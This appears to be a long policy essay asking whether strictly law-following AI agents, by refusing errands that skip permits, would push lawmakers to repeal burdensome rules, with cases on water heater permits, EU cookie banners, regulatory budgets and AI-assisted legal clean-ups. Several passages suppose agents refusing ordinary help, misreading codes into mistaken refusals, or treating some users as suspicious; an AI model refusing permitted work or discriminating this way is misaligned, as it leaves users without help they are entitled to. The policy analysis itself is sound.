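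But a council will run a trial only if it wants to know the answer, and a council that had come to depend on its $40 permit fees would have little reason to run one. Householders who skip the permit produce the evidence without asking anyone.

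## What would users pay, and could they avoid it?

Householders who skip a permit mostly do it to save money and time. If their agents refuse to help, they must either comply or find a way around the agent. The hopeful argument holds only if many of them comply and complain about the expense and delay.

### A water heater in Mountain View

Mountain View, California, has a real rule that resembles the invented tap permit. Owners of houses and duplexes need a permit before installing or replacing a water heater, according to the city's homeowner guide, *Water Heater*. The paperwork is light. An owner who installs a 30- to 150-gallon heater in the same place as the old one doesn't have to submit plans, while one who moves it must supply a site plan and a floor plan.

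The permit also has a better purpose than the one for taps, because an inspector can check the heater's flue and straps. A gas heater with a faulty flue can fill a house with carbon monoxide, and California requires owners to strap their heaters so that an earthquake cannot topple them.

Many Californians skip permits of this kind. The state's 2008 energy efficiency plan estimated that fewer than 10 percent of heating and cooling systems were installed with the required permit. The figure is only a rough guide for water heaters, because they are simpler to install.

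Cities also differ on whether they require the permit. PermitMint's *Do You Need a Permit to Replace a Water Heater?*, a guide from a commercial permit-lookup site, reports that nearly every American jurisdiction requires one for a like-for-like replacement, but that Chicago exempts homes in buildings of up to four storeys. A strict agent could have a heater replaced on Saturday in an exempt Chicago home, but would have to apply for a permit first in Mountain View.

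The wait for a permit is harder to predict than the paperwork. TECH Clean California, a programme that promotes electric heat pumps, found that permits for heat pump water heaters took an average of 5.9 days to issue across the state, but the time varied widely between jurisdictions. A permit for a gas heater is probably quicker, because heat pump water heaters often need new wiring.

Suppose a homeowner's gas heater fails on a Friday evening. Her agent tells her that the permit will cost $200 and take three working days, and that somebody must be home for the inspection. (The fee and the wait are invented.) She has four obvious choices.

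| Her choice | What it costs her | What the city learns |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent apply | $200, cold showers, a morning at home | One more application, perhaps a complaint |
| Ring a plumber herself and skip the permit | A few phone calls, a small risk of a penalty | Nothing |
| Hire a handyman who never asks about permits | Possibly worse work | Nothing |
| Move to a less scrupulous agent | Time spent setting it up | Nothing |

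A strictly law-following agent might not help with the second choice. It could compare prices for her, but once it knew her plan, it might refuse even to order the heater. The developer would notice the fourth choice, because it would lose a customer. It may then make its agent less strict, as Waymo did with its cars, without the city hearing anything.

She might also change what she buys. TECH Clean California found that permit delays are a significant barrier to replacing a gas heater with a heat pump in an emergency. A homeowner who wanted a heat pump because it is cleaner may settle for gas to get hot water sooner. She has obeyed the law, but nobody records that she gave up the heat pump.

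Suppose that Mountain View's owners replace 1,000 heaters a year and get permits for 200 of them. Owners then ask strict agents to handle 700 of the jobs. In 400 of these the owner accepts the permit, and in 300 the owner replaces the heater without the agent or a permit. The other 300 owners never ask an agent, and 60 of them apply for permits, the same 20% rate as before. Permits rise from 200 to 460 and fee income from $40,000 to $92,000, while 540 heaters still go in without a permit. City officials would see more than twice as many people using their service, but not the 300 owners who minded the permit most and bypassed their agents.

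The economist Albert Hirschman described this problem in 1970. He thought Nigeria's state railway stayed bad partly because its most demanding customers could send their goods by truck instead of complaining.

Owners can get around a law-following agent only while someone else is willing to break the rule. A plumber who takes bookings through his own law-following agent would also turn the homeowner down. If the law required every agent to obey, she would have to wait for the permit, find a plumber who still took bookings by telephone, or fit the heater herself. More owners would then complain about the rule instead of getting around it, so the argument that obedient agents would lead to repeal is stronger under such a law than if people can choose a less strict agent.

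### How people react to refusals

Most research on refusals so far has studied chatbots that answer questions rather than agents that run errands. In 2025 Mingqian Zheng and colleagues published an experiment in which 480 people judged 3,840 pairs of requests and replies. The way the chatbot refused affected their reactions much more than the reason the person had asked. Partial answers, which gave general information but left out the usable details, cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals.

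Also in 2025, Stefan Pasch analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two answers from unnamed models. Refusals on ethical grounds won less often than ordinary answers, and less often than refusals because the model was unable to help. People minded ethical refusals less when the request was sensitive. Few people would consider a request about a water heater sensitive, so the homeowner would probably mind a refusal more.

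Neither study followed people to see whether they changed products. Picking the other answer in Chatbot Arena takes no effort, but an agent may hold its user's calendar, payment details and years of correspondence, which makes it harder to replace. People who dislike a refusal may therefore keep their agent, particularly if it refuses only one errand in a hundred.

Developers can also make refusals easier to accept. An agent that ordered the heater, booked the plumber for the day after the permit was due, and found a gym with showers would annoy its user much less than one that only declined. She would then have less reason to switch agents or write to the council.

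### How Europe got its cookie banners

Europeans have had little chance to switch away from cookie banners, the notices that ask website visitors to accept or refuse tracking. Cookies are small text files that a site stores in the visitor's browser. They let a shop remember what is in a basket and also let advertisers follow people from site to site.

*Ban Cookie Banners* (Klonick, 2025) traces cookie banners through two decades of lawmaking. In 2000 a Dutch member of the European Parliament proposed banning cookies unless users explicitly agreed beforehand. Advertisers lobbied against this, and the ePrivacy Directive of 2002 required only that sites give users clear information and a chance to refuse. In 2009 the EU changed the text to require consent, although according to an addendum the change was not meant to alter the existing requirement. A group of national data protection regulators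 then decided that consent had to be effective and, in 2011, that it had to be given beforehand.

Member states implemented the directive differently, so the advertising industry settled on prominent notices to satisfy the broadest reading. For some years a site could treat continued browsing as agreement. The GDPR ended that in 2018 by requiring a clear affirmative act, and it let regulators fine companies up to 4% of their global revenue. The French regulator later fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept.

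Klonick attributes cookie banners to regulation, while noyb, a privacy campaign group, blames the tracking industry. Each has a point, because the law requires consent for most cookies that a site does not strictly need, but a site that uses only necessary cookies doesn't need a banner. Companies that wanted to keep tracking people passed the trouble of compliance on to their visitors.

Many companies also complied badly. Klonick cites an experiment in which removing the refusal button raised acceptance by 23 percentage points. noyb reports that only about 3–10% of people want to be tracked, depending on the study, but that misleading designs push consent rates as high as 90%. So visitors lost time to the rule, often without getting the choice it was supposed to give them.

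### One cent per banner

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates how much time users lost to cookie banners. It assumes that three-quarters of the EU's 450 million people browse the web, that each visits 100 sites a month, that 85% of these sites show a banner, and that each banner takes 3.5 seconds. That comes to just under an hour per user per year, or about 334 million hours a year in total.

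At the average hourly wage of €33.50, the time would be worth €11.2 billion. People browse mostly in their free time, so the Commission values it at 30% to 70% of that and arrives at €3.36 billion to €5.6 billion. The upper figure is an error, since 70% of €11.2 billion is €7.8 billion. The assumptions are also uncertain. Several come from Legiscope, a compliance software company, whose own estimate of 575 million hours assumes five seconds per banner.

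Even so, each banner costs its reader so little that few people protest. At the lower value of time, about €10 an hour, the cost is about one cent per banner.

People still complained about banners, and most of them blamed the EU. noyb says banners have become a symbol of excessive European regulation. The fourth step of the hopeful argument, in which people see the burden and blame the rule, had largely happened, but repeal did not follow. In 2017 the Commission proposed letting people set their preferences once in their browser. Governments and Parliament never agreed on a final text. In a 2022 evaluation, only three of 30 national authorities said the consent rule worked well. The Commission dropped its browser proposal in 2025.

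Klonick suggests that the banners suited regulators, who could point to them as proof that they had protected privacy, and companies that had already paid to comply and preferred a familiar rule to a new one. Some users installed browser extensions that hide the banners or click them away, which spared the people who were most irritated.

### The reform that lost its browser signal

On 19 November 2025 the Commission tried again with the Digital Omnibus, the package of changes to EU digital law that also proposed a narrower definition of personal data. Sites would no longer need consent for some low-risk purposes, such as counting their own visitors. They would have to let people refuse with one click, and could not ask again for six months after a refusal. The most important change for users is a new Article 88b, which would require sites to respect a choice set in the browser, though media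 companies would be exempt.

*Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) describes the cookie reform as the only proposal in the package not meant primarily to help companies. It was also the part that governments rejected. *EU governments' talks on digital simplification rules fail to reach consensus* (Tar and Newman, 2026) reports that by early June 2026 a majority wanted to delete the browser-level system and asked for a study of the economic effects. PPC Land reports that the Council, which represents the member states, left the system out of its 18 June text after intense lobbying in which Google played a central role.

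Industry modelling had put the cost of the browser signal to European businesses at €40–50 billion a year in lost revenue. noyb calls the figures in Google's lobbying paper far-fetched, because the proposal exempted the media and still let users give consent to particular sites. Both sides have a stake in the answer, but a company that expects to lose millions will send lobbyists to Brussels, unlike a user who expects to save €10.

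In September, nineteen digital rights groups supported users with an open letter asking lawmakers to keep the Commission's proposal (Euractiv, *Simplification des bannières de cookies*), but the letter did not persuade the governments.

The Council settled its position on 21 October 2026. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the position lists six purposes for which sites would not need consent, including measuring ads matched only to the page a visitor is reading. A site would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again. Germany, which voted against the text along with Austria and Estonia, thought three months would be enough (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The European Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027. The two bodies can negotiate a final law only after that,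 and Parliament could still try to restore the browser signal.

Annoyance probably helped put cookies into the package, since the Commission names "consent fatigue" as a problem it wants to solve. But it doesn't explain the timing, because Europeans had been irritated for more than a decade by then. The Commission acted as part of a wider drive to make European business more competitive. Ministers gave similar reasons in October. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* quotes Ireland's minister for European affairs as saying the measures would reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation.

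The Council's choices also fit this explanation. Governments kept the exemptions, which save companies money and spare users some banners, but removed the browser signal, which would have spared users many more banners at companies' expense. Several American states already make companies honor a browser signal that opts users out of tracking, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and California will require browsers to offer one from 2027. So such a signal can work, at least under laws that let sites track people until they object.

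AI agents could change who complains about consent banners. An agent that browses for its user can refuse every banner in a fraction of a second, so the user never has to see one. If most people's agents did this, users would lose interest in reform, while publishers that live on targeted advertising would lose much of their income and might start demanding it. Pressure on lawmakers would then come from publishers, who would probably ask for fewer consent requirements rather than a better way to refuse.

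### Who pays most

Costs that are small on average can be a burden for small organisations. The Commission puts the average cost of a cookie banner at about €400 per website per year. That is 0.8% of annual sales for a shop that sells €50,000 a year, and 0.008% for one that sells €5 million. Large publishers spend more, and one trade association told the Commission that a medium-sized publisher pays €100,000 to €500,000 a year. Publishers also complain that the biggest technology companies avoid much of the trouble because they obtain consent once, when people create an account.

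The water heater permit also burdens some people more than others. A software engineer can work from home on the day of the inspection, while a cleaner may lose a day's pay on top of the $200. A property company has staff who know which clerk to call when an agent has misread the code. Someone without a lawyer or such contacts is more likely to accept the agent's mistaken refusal as the law.

People whose income depends on officials overlooking violations would lose more than a day's pay. For example, a woman might cook at home and sell lunches to her neighbours without the required licence, while the local inspector knows and leaves her alone. If the agents that buy her ingredients, take her orders and handle her payments all refuse to help an unlicensed business, she may have to close, even though no official decided that she should. She is also unlikely to lobby for a simpler licence,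 because she would have to admit to breaking the current rule.

A strict agent might treat people differently even when they ask for the same thing. O'Keefe and colleagues warn in the workshop proceedings that an agent might learn from its training that men commit more violent crimes than women, and then refuse a man something it would do for a woman. That could itself be unlawful discrimination. An agent that treated permit questions from only some homeowners as suspicious would reproduce the selective enforcement it was supposed to end.

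### Who gains when the rule is obeyed

Other people would be better off, including many who have no say in whether the rule is obeyed today. For example, a tenant breathes the air in her flat but doesn't choose the plumber who fits the landlord's gas heater. If the landlord's AI agent won't proceed without a permit, an inspector checks the flue before she moves in.

Whether that is worth the money depends on how often inspections find something dangerous. Suppose full compliance costs owners $200 a year for each of 1,000 heaters, or $200,000 in total, and inspectors find dangerous faults in 20. If one in 20 of those faults would have seriously injured somebody, the city prevents one injury a year for $200,000, which most people would think a bargain. If only one in 1,000 would have caused such an injury, each injury prevented costs $10 million.

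Visitors to websites would also gain from stricter compliance. A law-following agent building a shop's website would refuse to hide the button for declining cookies, even if the owner asked it to. If noyb's figures are roughly right, most visitors would then decline. The banners, which now take visitors an hour a year, would still be a nuisance, but the consent rule would give visitors a real choice.

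The same goes for businesses that already obey. A plumber who includes the permit in his price quotes $1,900 and loses the job to a rival who leaves it out and quotes $1,700. Once homeowners' agents insist on permits, he stops losing those jobs. He also has a good reason to defend the permit at the council meeting if anyone proposes to abolish it, and he is more likely to attend than a homeowner who waited three days for hot water last spring.

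## When do lawmakers repeal a rule, and when do they grant an exemption?

In the last step of the hopeful argument, lawmakers see how burdensome a rule is and repeal it. The plumber who defends the permit at a council meeting casts doubt on that step. Lawmakers can know that a rule is useless and still keep it. Since 2012 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has sent Congress a yearly report on a series of dollar coins honouring past presidents, and has used it to recommend that Congress end the reporting requirement. The Treasury had stopped making the coins for circulation before the Federal Reserve first recommended this. The coin programme ended in 2016, but the reporting requirement is still law.

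In *Code Rot*, Ho, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) use the coin report to illustrate code rot, their term for the build-up of legal provisions that are obsolete, invalid or hopelessly tangled. They blame incentives, because voters notice a new law but seldom notice when somebody tidies up an old one, and no office has the job of clearing out provisions that no longer work.

### Why a bad rule can survive

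Some bad rules have defenders, and strict compliance can create new ones. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Before agents arrived, householders got permits for about 100 of the 2,000 taps they replaced each year, and the town collected $4,000. If agents get a permit for every tap, the town collects $80,000, enough to pay a clerk. The clerk could lose that job if the town repealed the permit, and so would have a strong reason to defend it. Each householder would have little reason to fight it, because they lose only $40 and some time once every several years.

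Large, unorganised groups do sometimes win. Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American cities and what they could charge. Most big airlines wanted to keep the system, and passengers had no comparable organisation. But Senator Edward Kennedy used hearings to compare the board's fares with much lower ones on flights within Texas and California, which the board did not control. Congress then deregulated the industry. Passengers did not have to organise, because an ambitious politician took up their cause and could show the public a striking comparison.

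Repeal also requires the same approvals as enactment, while the old rule stays in force without a vote. Suppose a repeal bill needs the approval of a committee, two chambers and a president, and each independently has a 70% chance of agreeing. The bill would pass only 24% of the time.

Even harmless repeals can take years. Ho and colleagues describe a bill that Britain's law commissions drafted in 2015 to repeal more than 200 obsolete enactments, the oldest from 1267. Parliament had passed nineteen such bills since 1965 but had still not passed this one in 2023. Argentina's government sent Congress a bill in October 2024 to remove about seventy laws it considered obsolete. That bill lapsed without a vote. A second version passed the lower house in May 2026, after deputies cut parts of it, including the repeal of two provisions that benefited legislators. It was still before the Senate in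 late July.

### Laws that people want to keep and break

Legislators may also fear that repealing a law will look like approving of the conduct it bans. In the 1960s a commission revising New York's criminal code left adultery out of its draft. Legislators put the offence back after critics objected that dropping it might seem to endorse infidelity, and it stayed in the code for almost sixty more years.

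Thurman Arnold, a Yale law professor, had already explained laws of this kind in *The Symbols of Government* (1935). He thought most unenforced criminal laws survive because they satisfy moral objections to things people do anyway. People don't want the laws enforced because they want to keep doing those things, but the laws remain "unrepealed because we want to preserve our morals". Samuels explains in *Legal Realism and the Burden of Symbolism* that Arnold thought legal symbols served a real purpose in society, so he was not simply mocking hypocrisy.

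Arnold was writing soon after Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol that ended in 1933. *Nullification*, a chapter written while the ban was in force, mentions some evidence that legislators passed severe liquor laws expecting lax officials to soften them. Everyone could see that the ban was not fully enforced, but they disagreed about what to do. The chapter describes how both sides said that disrespect for one law leads to contempt for all, which supporters took as a reason to enforce the ban and opponents took as a reason to repeal it.

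If Arnold is right, strict agents would reveal little about such laws, because people already know that others break them. But users would have to give up the law, the conduct it forbids or the strict agent, and changing the agent would usually be easiest. Few people attach moral importance to a tap permit, but a councillor who votes to abolish a safety rule may still have to explain that vote the next time a kitchen floods.

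### How often governments end what they started

Research on how long government bodies last gives conflicting answers. Herbert Kaufman (1976) found that 148 (85%) of 175 US federal organisations that existed in 1923 were still operating in 1973. David Lewis (2002) found that 62% of federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by 1997. The samples explain much of the difference. Kaufman included only organisations that were already established in 1923, so he missed any that appeared and disappeared between then and 1973.

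Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) tracked the federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003 and found that Congress often cut or ended them. This was more likely when the party make-up of Congress had shifted since the programme was created. Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead studied major repeals by Congress from 1877 to 2012 and found that repeal was most likely when a united party took power after a long period in the minority.

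Programmes and agencies need money every year, which gives legislators a regular reason to reconsider them. A permit rule needs no budget and may bring in money, and promising to end permits for kitchen taps is unlikely to win a party an election. Such rules probably last longer than these figures suggest, though none of these studies measured that.

### Counting rules and measuring burdens

Some governments have set themselves targets for repealing rules. During the Asian financial crisis in 1998, President Kim Dae-jung told South Korea's ministries to abolish half their regulations within the year. They abolished 5,430 out of 11,125 and revised another 2,411. By 2013 the official count had passed 15,000, though changes in what officials counted explain part of the rise.

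British Columbia's cuts lasted longer. In 2001 the Canadian province promised to remove a third of its regulatory requirements within three years. Officials first had to count them, and found roughly 330,000 steps that a person or business had to take. The province beat its target, and a decade later the total was still about 40% below the starting point, partly because ministries had to remove an old requirement whenever they added a new one. Coffey and McLaughlin (2021) estimated that the reform raised the province's annual economic growth by about one percentage point. But the government also cut personal income tax rates by about a quarter in 2001, so it is hard to know how much of the extra growth came from removing requirements.

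A *regulatory budget* limits the number or total cost of new rules, so agencies must remove old ones to make room. President Trump's 2025 order requires US agencies to remove ten regulations for each new one and to bring the total cost of new regulations well below zero, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026). In the order's first eight months, OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, counted 646 deregulatory actions and 5 significant new regulatory ones, and put the savings at $211.8 billion, according to its *Final Accounting for Fiscal Year 2025 under EO 14192*.

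The ratio of 129 to 1 exaggerates the change in the rulebook. Only 218 of the 646 actions altered the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains the government's general and permanent rules. The ratio also compares removals of any size with only those new rules that count as significant. Among rules with large economic effects, Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* finds a ratio of about two to one. The institute favours deregulation, so it had no obvious reason to understate the ratio.

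The savings came mostly from a few rules. American Action Forum's *2025* (2026) puts net savings for calendar year 2025 at $129.7 billion and attributes most of that to two actions. *The 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026), from the same think tank, reports about $1.1 trillion in savings so far in fiscal 2026, much of it from a single rulemaking. Both figures estimate avoided costs and do not show what the public lost when the rules were removed.

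An agency can therefore remove hundreds of rules without helping anyone much. Ho and colleagues note that numerical targets in Trump's first term led agencies to favour removing minor or outdated rules. A council that had to cut a third of its rules could start with outdated ones on horse troughs and keep the tap permit.

### What AI tools have found

Governments might repeal the wrong rules because they cannot find the ones they should repeal. AI has made the search cheap enough to test that explanation. NVIDIA, which sells chips for AI systems, reports that a Stanford system called STARA did a piece of legal research in 20 minutes for 86 cents, while the same work would take two people 8 to 13.5 hours and cost about $3,000.

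San Francisco has used STARA on its laws and resolutions, which total about 16 million words. When the city's voters considered cutting the number of city commissions in 2024, nobody had a complete list of them. STARA found all 113 that the City Attorney's office knew about and more than thirty others. Ho and colleagues, who include the system's developers, then worked with the office to find every report that the law requires city departments to write, and found 528.

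The city's legislature, the Board of Supervisors, had no power to change about forty of these requirements. When city lawyers asked departments about the rest, some departments discovered duties they had never heard of. City officials had been breaking these rules much as householders skip permits. The Planning Department, for example, was failing to produce about half of its recurring reports and knew of no complaints. One report it did produce overstated evictions by 1,600, and apparently no reader noticed.

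On 14 July 2026 the supervisors voted 7–4 for a 362-page ordinance that deletes or consolidates 174 of the 528 requirements, by Ho and colleagues' count. The true figure may be slightly lower, because 174 is about the number in the original proposal and supervisors restored some reports before the vote. The restored reports cover domestic violence data, sexual harassment and help for small businesses (Mission Local, 2026). Opponents also objected to auditing the city's use of surveillance technology every five years instead of every year. A report that seems unnecessary to the department writing it may still protect other people.

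Reporting requirements are also among the easiest rules to repeal. The burden falls on officials who can speak directly to lawmakers, and lawmakers can usually repeal one requirement without affecting another rule. Ho and colleagues chose reporting requirements partly for that reason. They say permit requirements are harder to revise because each belongs to a larger scheme, and removing one might mean changing dozens of other provisions.

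San Francisco has had more trouble with its commissions. A city task force recommended eliminating or merging more than 40% of 152 boards and commissions (Local News Matters, *San Francisco task force recommends cutting over 40% of city's boards*, 2026). Ho and colleagues report that the city has struggled to shut them down, even with the fuller list.

Ohio used an AI tool from the consulting firm Deloitte and rescinded about 930 rules, most of which were obsolete or duplicates. Of these, 517 covered lottery games that the Lottery Commission presumably knew it no longer sold, and 179 were duplicate horse-racing rules. One of the more useful changes let the tax department replace 600,000 certified letters a year with electronic messages, saving an estimated $3.4 million annually. Ho and colleagues think the agencies, not the AI, identified reforms like this.

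Virginia cut much more, removing or simplifying more than 119,000 requirements, or 35.7%, and saving $1.4 billion a year, according to *ORM Achievements* from the state's Office of Regulatory Management. But staff did most of the work by hand. The Royal Examiner reports that a spokesman for Glenn Youngkin, then the governor, said AI had played no role in the first 25% cut. A later pilot used AI to compare regulations with the statutes behind them and identify which regulations the state had to keep and which it could change. Bull, who ran the office responsible, adds in *AI-Empowered Regulatory Reform* that the tools could produce a rough cost-benefit analysis in about 20 seconds, making an educated guess where they found no source.

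Youngkin's successor, Abigail Spanberger, rescinded the reduction drive and all guidance on the AI pilot in her order of 30 June 2026, *Development and Review of State Agency Regulations* (Governor of Virginia, 2026). The order does not restore the requirements already cut, but it shows how easily a programme to cut rules can end when its sponsor leaves office.

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, had the most ambitious plan. According to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, it planned to run about 200,000 federal rules through an AI tool and delete half of them by January 2026. The housing department used the tool on 1,083 sections in under two weeks, and an employee said it made several errors. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* reports that elimination was "the default case" for the staff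 who received the tool's recommendations.

| Government | Rules searched or targeted | What changed | AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 528 required reports | About 174 deleted or consolidated | Found the reports |
| Ohio | The state's administrative rules | About 930 rescinded, 696 of them on lottery games or horse racing | Unclear |
| Virginia | All state regulations | More than 119,000 requirements cut or simplified | None in the first 25% cut |
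| US federal agencies | About 200,000 rules, half of them to go | 218 actions changing the federal code by September 2025 | Unclear; errors at the housing department |

Some of the federal figures count rules and others count actions, and one action can delete many rules. Agencies took some of those actions without AI. The last count also ended before DOGE's deadline.

Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (2026) describes a scan of 500 million words of law from all fifty states. The scan suggests that California's agencies may never have completed 30% of the recurring reports the law requires of them. Maryland agencies named 20% of their reports as candidates for elimination or merger. New York's governor ordered a "regulatory reset" in July, drawing on the scan.

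Missing information was part of the problem in San Francisco, whose City Attorney said his office would never have attempted the project without STARA. But the Federal Reserve has told Congress exactly which provision to delete, and Congress has not deleted it. Information seems to help most when the rule has few defenders and somebody in power already wants to act.

These tools also find a different kind of rule from the one agents would expose. They are good at finding obsolete or duplicated text, and the tap permit is neither.

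### Cheaper ways to calm people down

A council under pressure over the permit has several alternatives to repeal. One is for officials to announce that they will not enforce the rule. In a short 2013 memo, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors to leave most marijuana businesses alone if they complied with state laws that had legalised the drug. This did not require a vote in Congress. The department withdrew the memo in 2018, when the federal ban was still in place.

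Lawmakers can also do nothing and let a rule fall out of use. Ho and colleagues found that San Francisco still requires bakeries that deliver bread to keep a pine box with two coats of paint. Nobody enforces that rule, so there is no need to campaign against it.

Lawmakers have long avoided repealing rules by not enforcing them or by letting them fall into disuse. Neither approach would work with strictly obedient agents. An agent would keep applying for tap permits after the council had promised to ignore violations, and a bakery's agent would still order the pine box. This is the best reason to think that such agents would lead to more repeals than earlier episodes of strict enforcement did.

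But lawmakers could still grant an exemption instead of repealing the rule. An exemption usually needs a vote or a formal ruling, but it can satisfy the people complaining loudest while the rule's defenders keep most of what they want. In England, many registered electricians and heating engineers can certify their own work, while an unregistered person must usually apply to the council for approval for the same job. Utah has an AI office that can temporarily relax state rules for companies testing AI products. The town could likewise waive the permit for any tap job booked through an approved agent, on the grounds that the agent checks the plumber's licence and keeps a record. If agents handled 1,800 of the 2,000 taps, only 200 householders a year would still have a reason to complain, mostly people who could not afford an agent or did not want one.

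Developers could make even an exemption unnecessary by shortening the list of laws their agents obey. O'Keefe and colleagues did not propose that agents follow every law, so a developer could drop minor permit rules and still be following their proposal. If a legislature required agents to follow the law, it could add a clause limiting that duty to laws against serious crimes. Agents would then not have to follow thousands of petty rules, and lawmakers would not have to defend or repeal any of them.

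| Alternative to repeal | What it costs lawmakers | Would it satisfy a strictly obedient agent? | Who must still obey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official promise not to enforce | Little; officials can issue it | No | Everyone, on paper |
| Disuse | Nothing | No | Everyone, on paper |
| Exemption for approved agents | A vote or ruling | Yes | People without such an agent |
| Shorter list of laws for agents | Nothing if developers write it; one vote if the legislature does | The agent would no longer be strict | Everyone except the agent |

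Lawmakers are most likely to grant an exemption when the people complaining are easy to define and someone else wants the rule to stay, as with the driverless trucks and the children's lemonade stands. Repeal is more likely when the rule has no serious defenders, when it burdens people close to the lawmakers, or when a new majority campaigned against it. Lawmakers would probably exempt approved agents from the tap permit, because those agents are easy to define and the clerk and the plumbers would defend keeping it for everyone else.

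### Making lawmakers answer

A public log of agents' refusals, sorted by rule, would be the simplest way to make the problems they reveal harder for lawmakers to ignore. A council could then see, for example, that agents had refused 1,400 tap jobs last year because of the words "any alteration". But San Francisco's experience with government reports suggests that officials might not read the log or notice if it stopped arriving, so someone would need a duty to respond to it.

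Spanberger's order is a possible model because it requires Virginia's agencies to review each regulation every four years and consider the complaints they have received. Agencies could count AI agents' refusals as complaints. But agencies can easily neglect their duty to review. Virginia law already required these reviews, and Youngkin's administration complained that agencies had largely ignored them.

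An *automatic review trigger* would give the council a deadline to reconsider any rule that often leads agents to refuse work. For example, if agents logged more than 500 refusals under one clause in a year, and a sample confirmed that they had read the clause correctly, the council would have to vote within ninety days to keep, change or repeal it. The count would have to be of separate households, because otherwise a trade group could reach the threshold by having its agents attempt the same forbidden job thousands of times. Bad rules could set off the trigger, but so could good rules that people dislike, such as a gas safety rule that costs landlords money and protects their tenants.

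Expiry dates go further, because a rule disappears unless lawmakers renew it. Idaho's administrative rules expire every year unless the legislature reauthorises them. It usually does, but in 2019 it failed to, and officials had to decide which rules to reissue. They held more than forty public meetings and, within six months, had cut or simplified 40% of the state's regulations. They had already begun a review under the governor's orders, so the lapse was not the only cause.

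Good rules can expire too. If renewal needs the same four approvals, each 70% likely, a rule that most people at every stage support has a 24% chance of surviving. The federal ban on assault weapons expired in 2004 because Congress did not renew it, although polls showed that most Americans wanted to keep it. Expiry dates also have no effect if nobody applies them. San Francisco's own rules say that most advisory bodies should have an expiry date, but a civil grand jury found in 2024 that more than three-quarters did not. Stanford's researchers now offer states a model law that would make reporting requirements expire automatically, and those are safer to start with than gas safety rules.

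Ho and colleagues propose a different remedy for Congress, modelled on the commissions that chose which US military bases to close. An expert body would assemble a package of obsolete provisions, which Congress would have to accept or reject whole, without amendments. This would stop each provision's defenders from getting it removed from the package. But San Francisco's supervisors used an amendment to restore the domestic violence reports, and one of them, Myrna Melgar, had used Anthropic's Claude to work out what the 362 pages changed. Without amendments, they would have had to give up those reports or reject the entire clean-up. Ho and colleagues would limit the packages to provisions that no longer work, which would reduce the risk of losing useful ones but also exclude the tap permit.

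An exemption could also be a step towards repeal if it had an expiry date. Suppose the council waives the permit for approved agents for two years, after which the waiver must either cover everyone or end. By then insurers could report how many of about 3,600 taps fitted without permits had leaked, and householders who still needed permits would know when to demand the same treatment. The council would also have to resist pressure to renew the waiver for agents alone, since that would satisfy nearly everyone still complaining.
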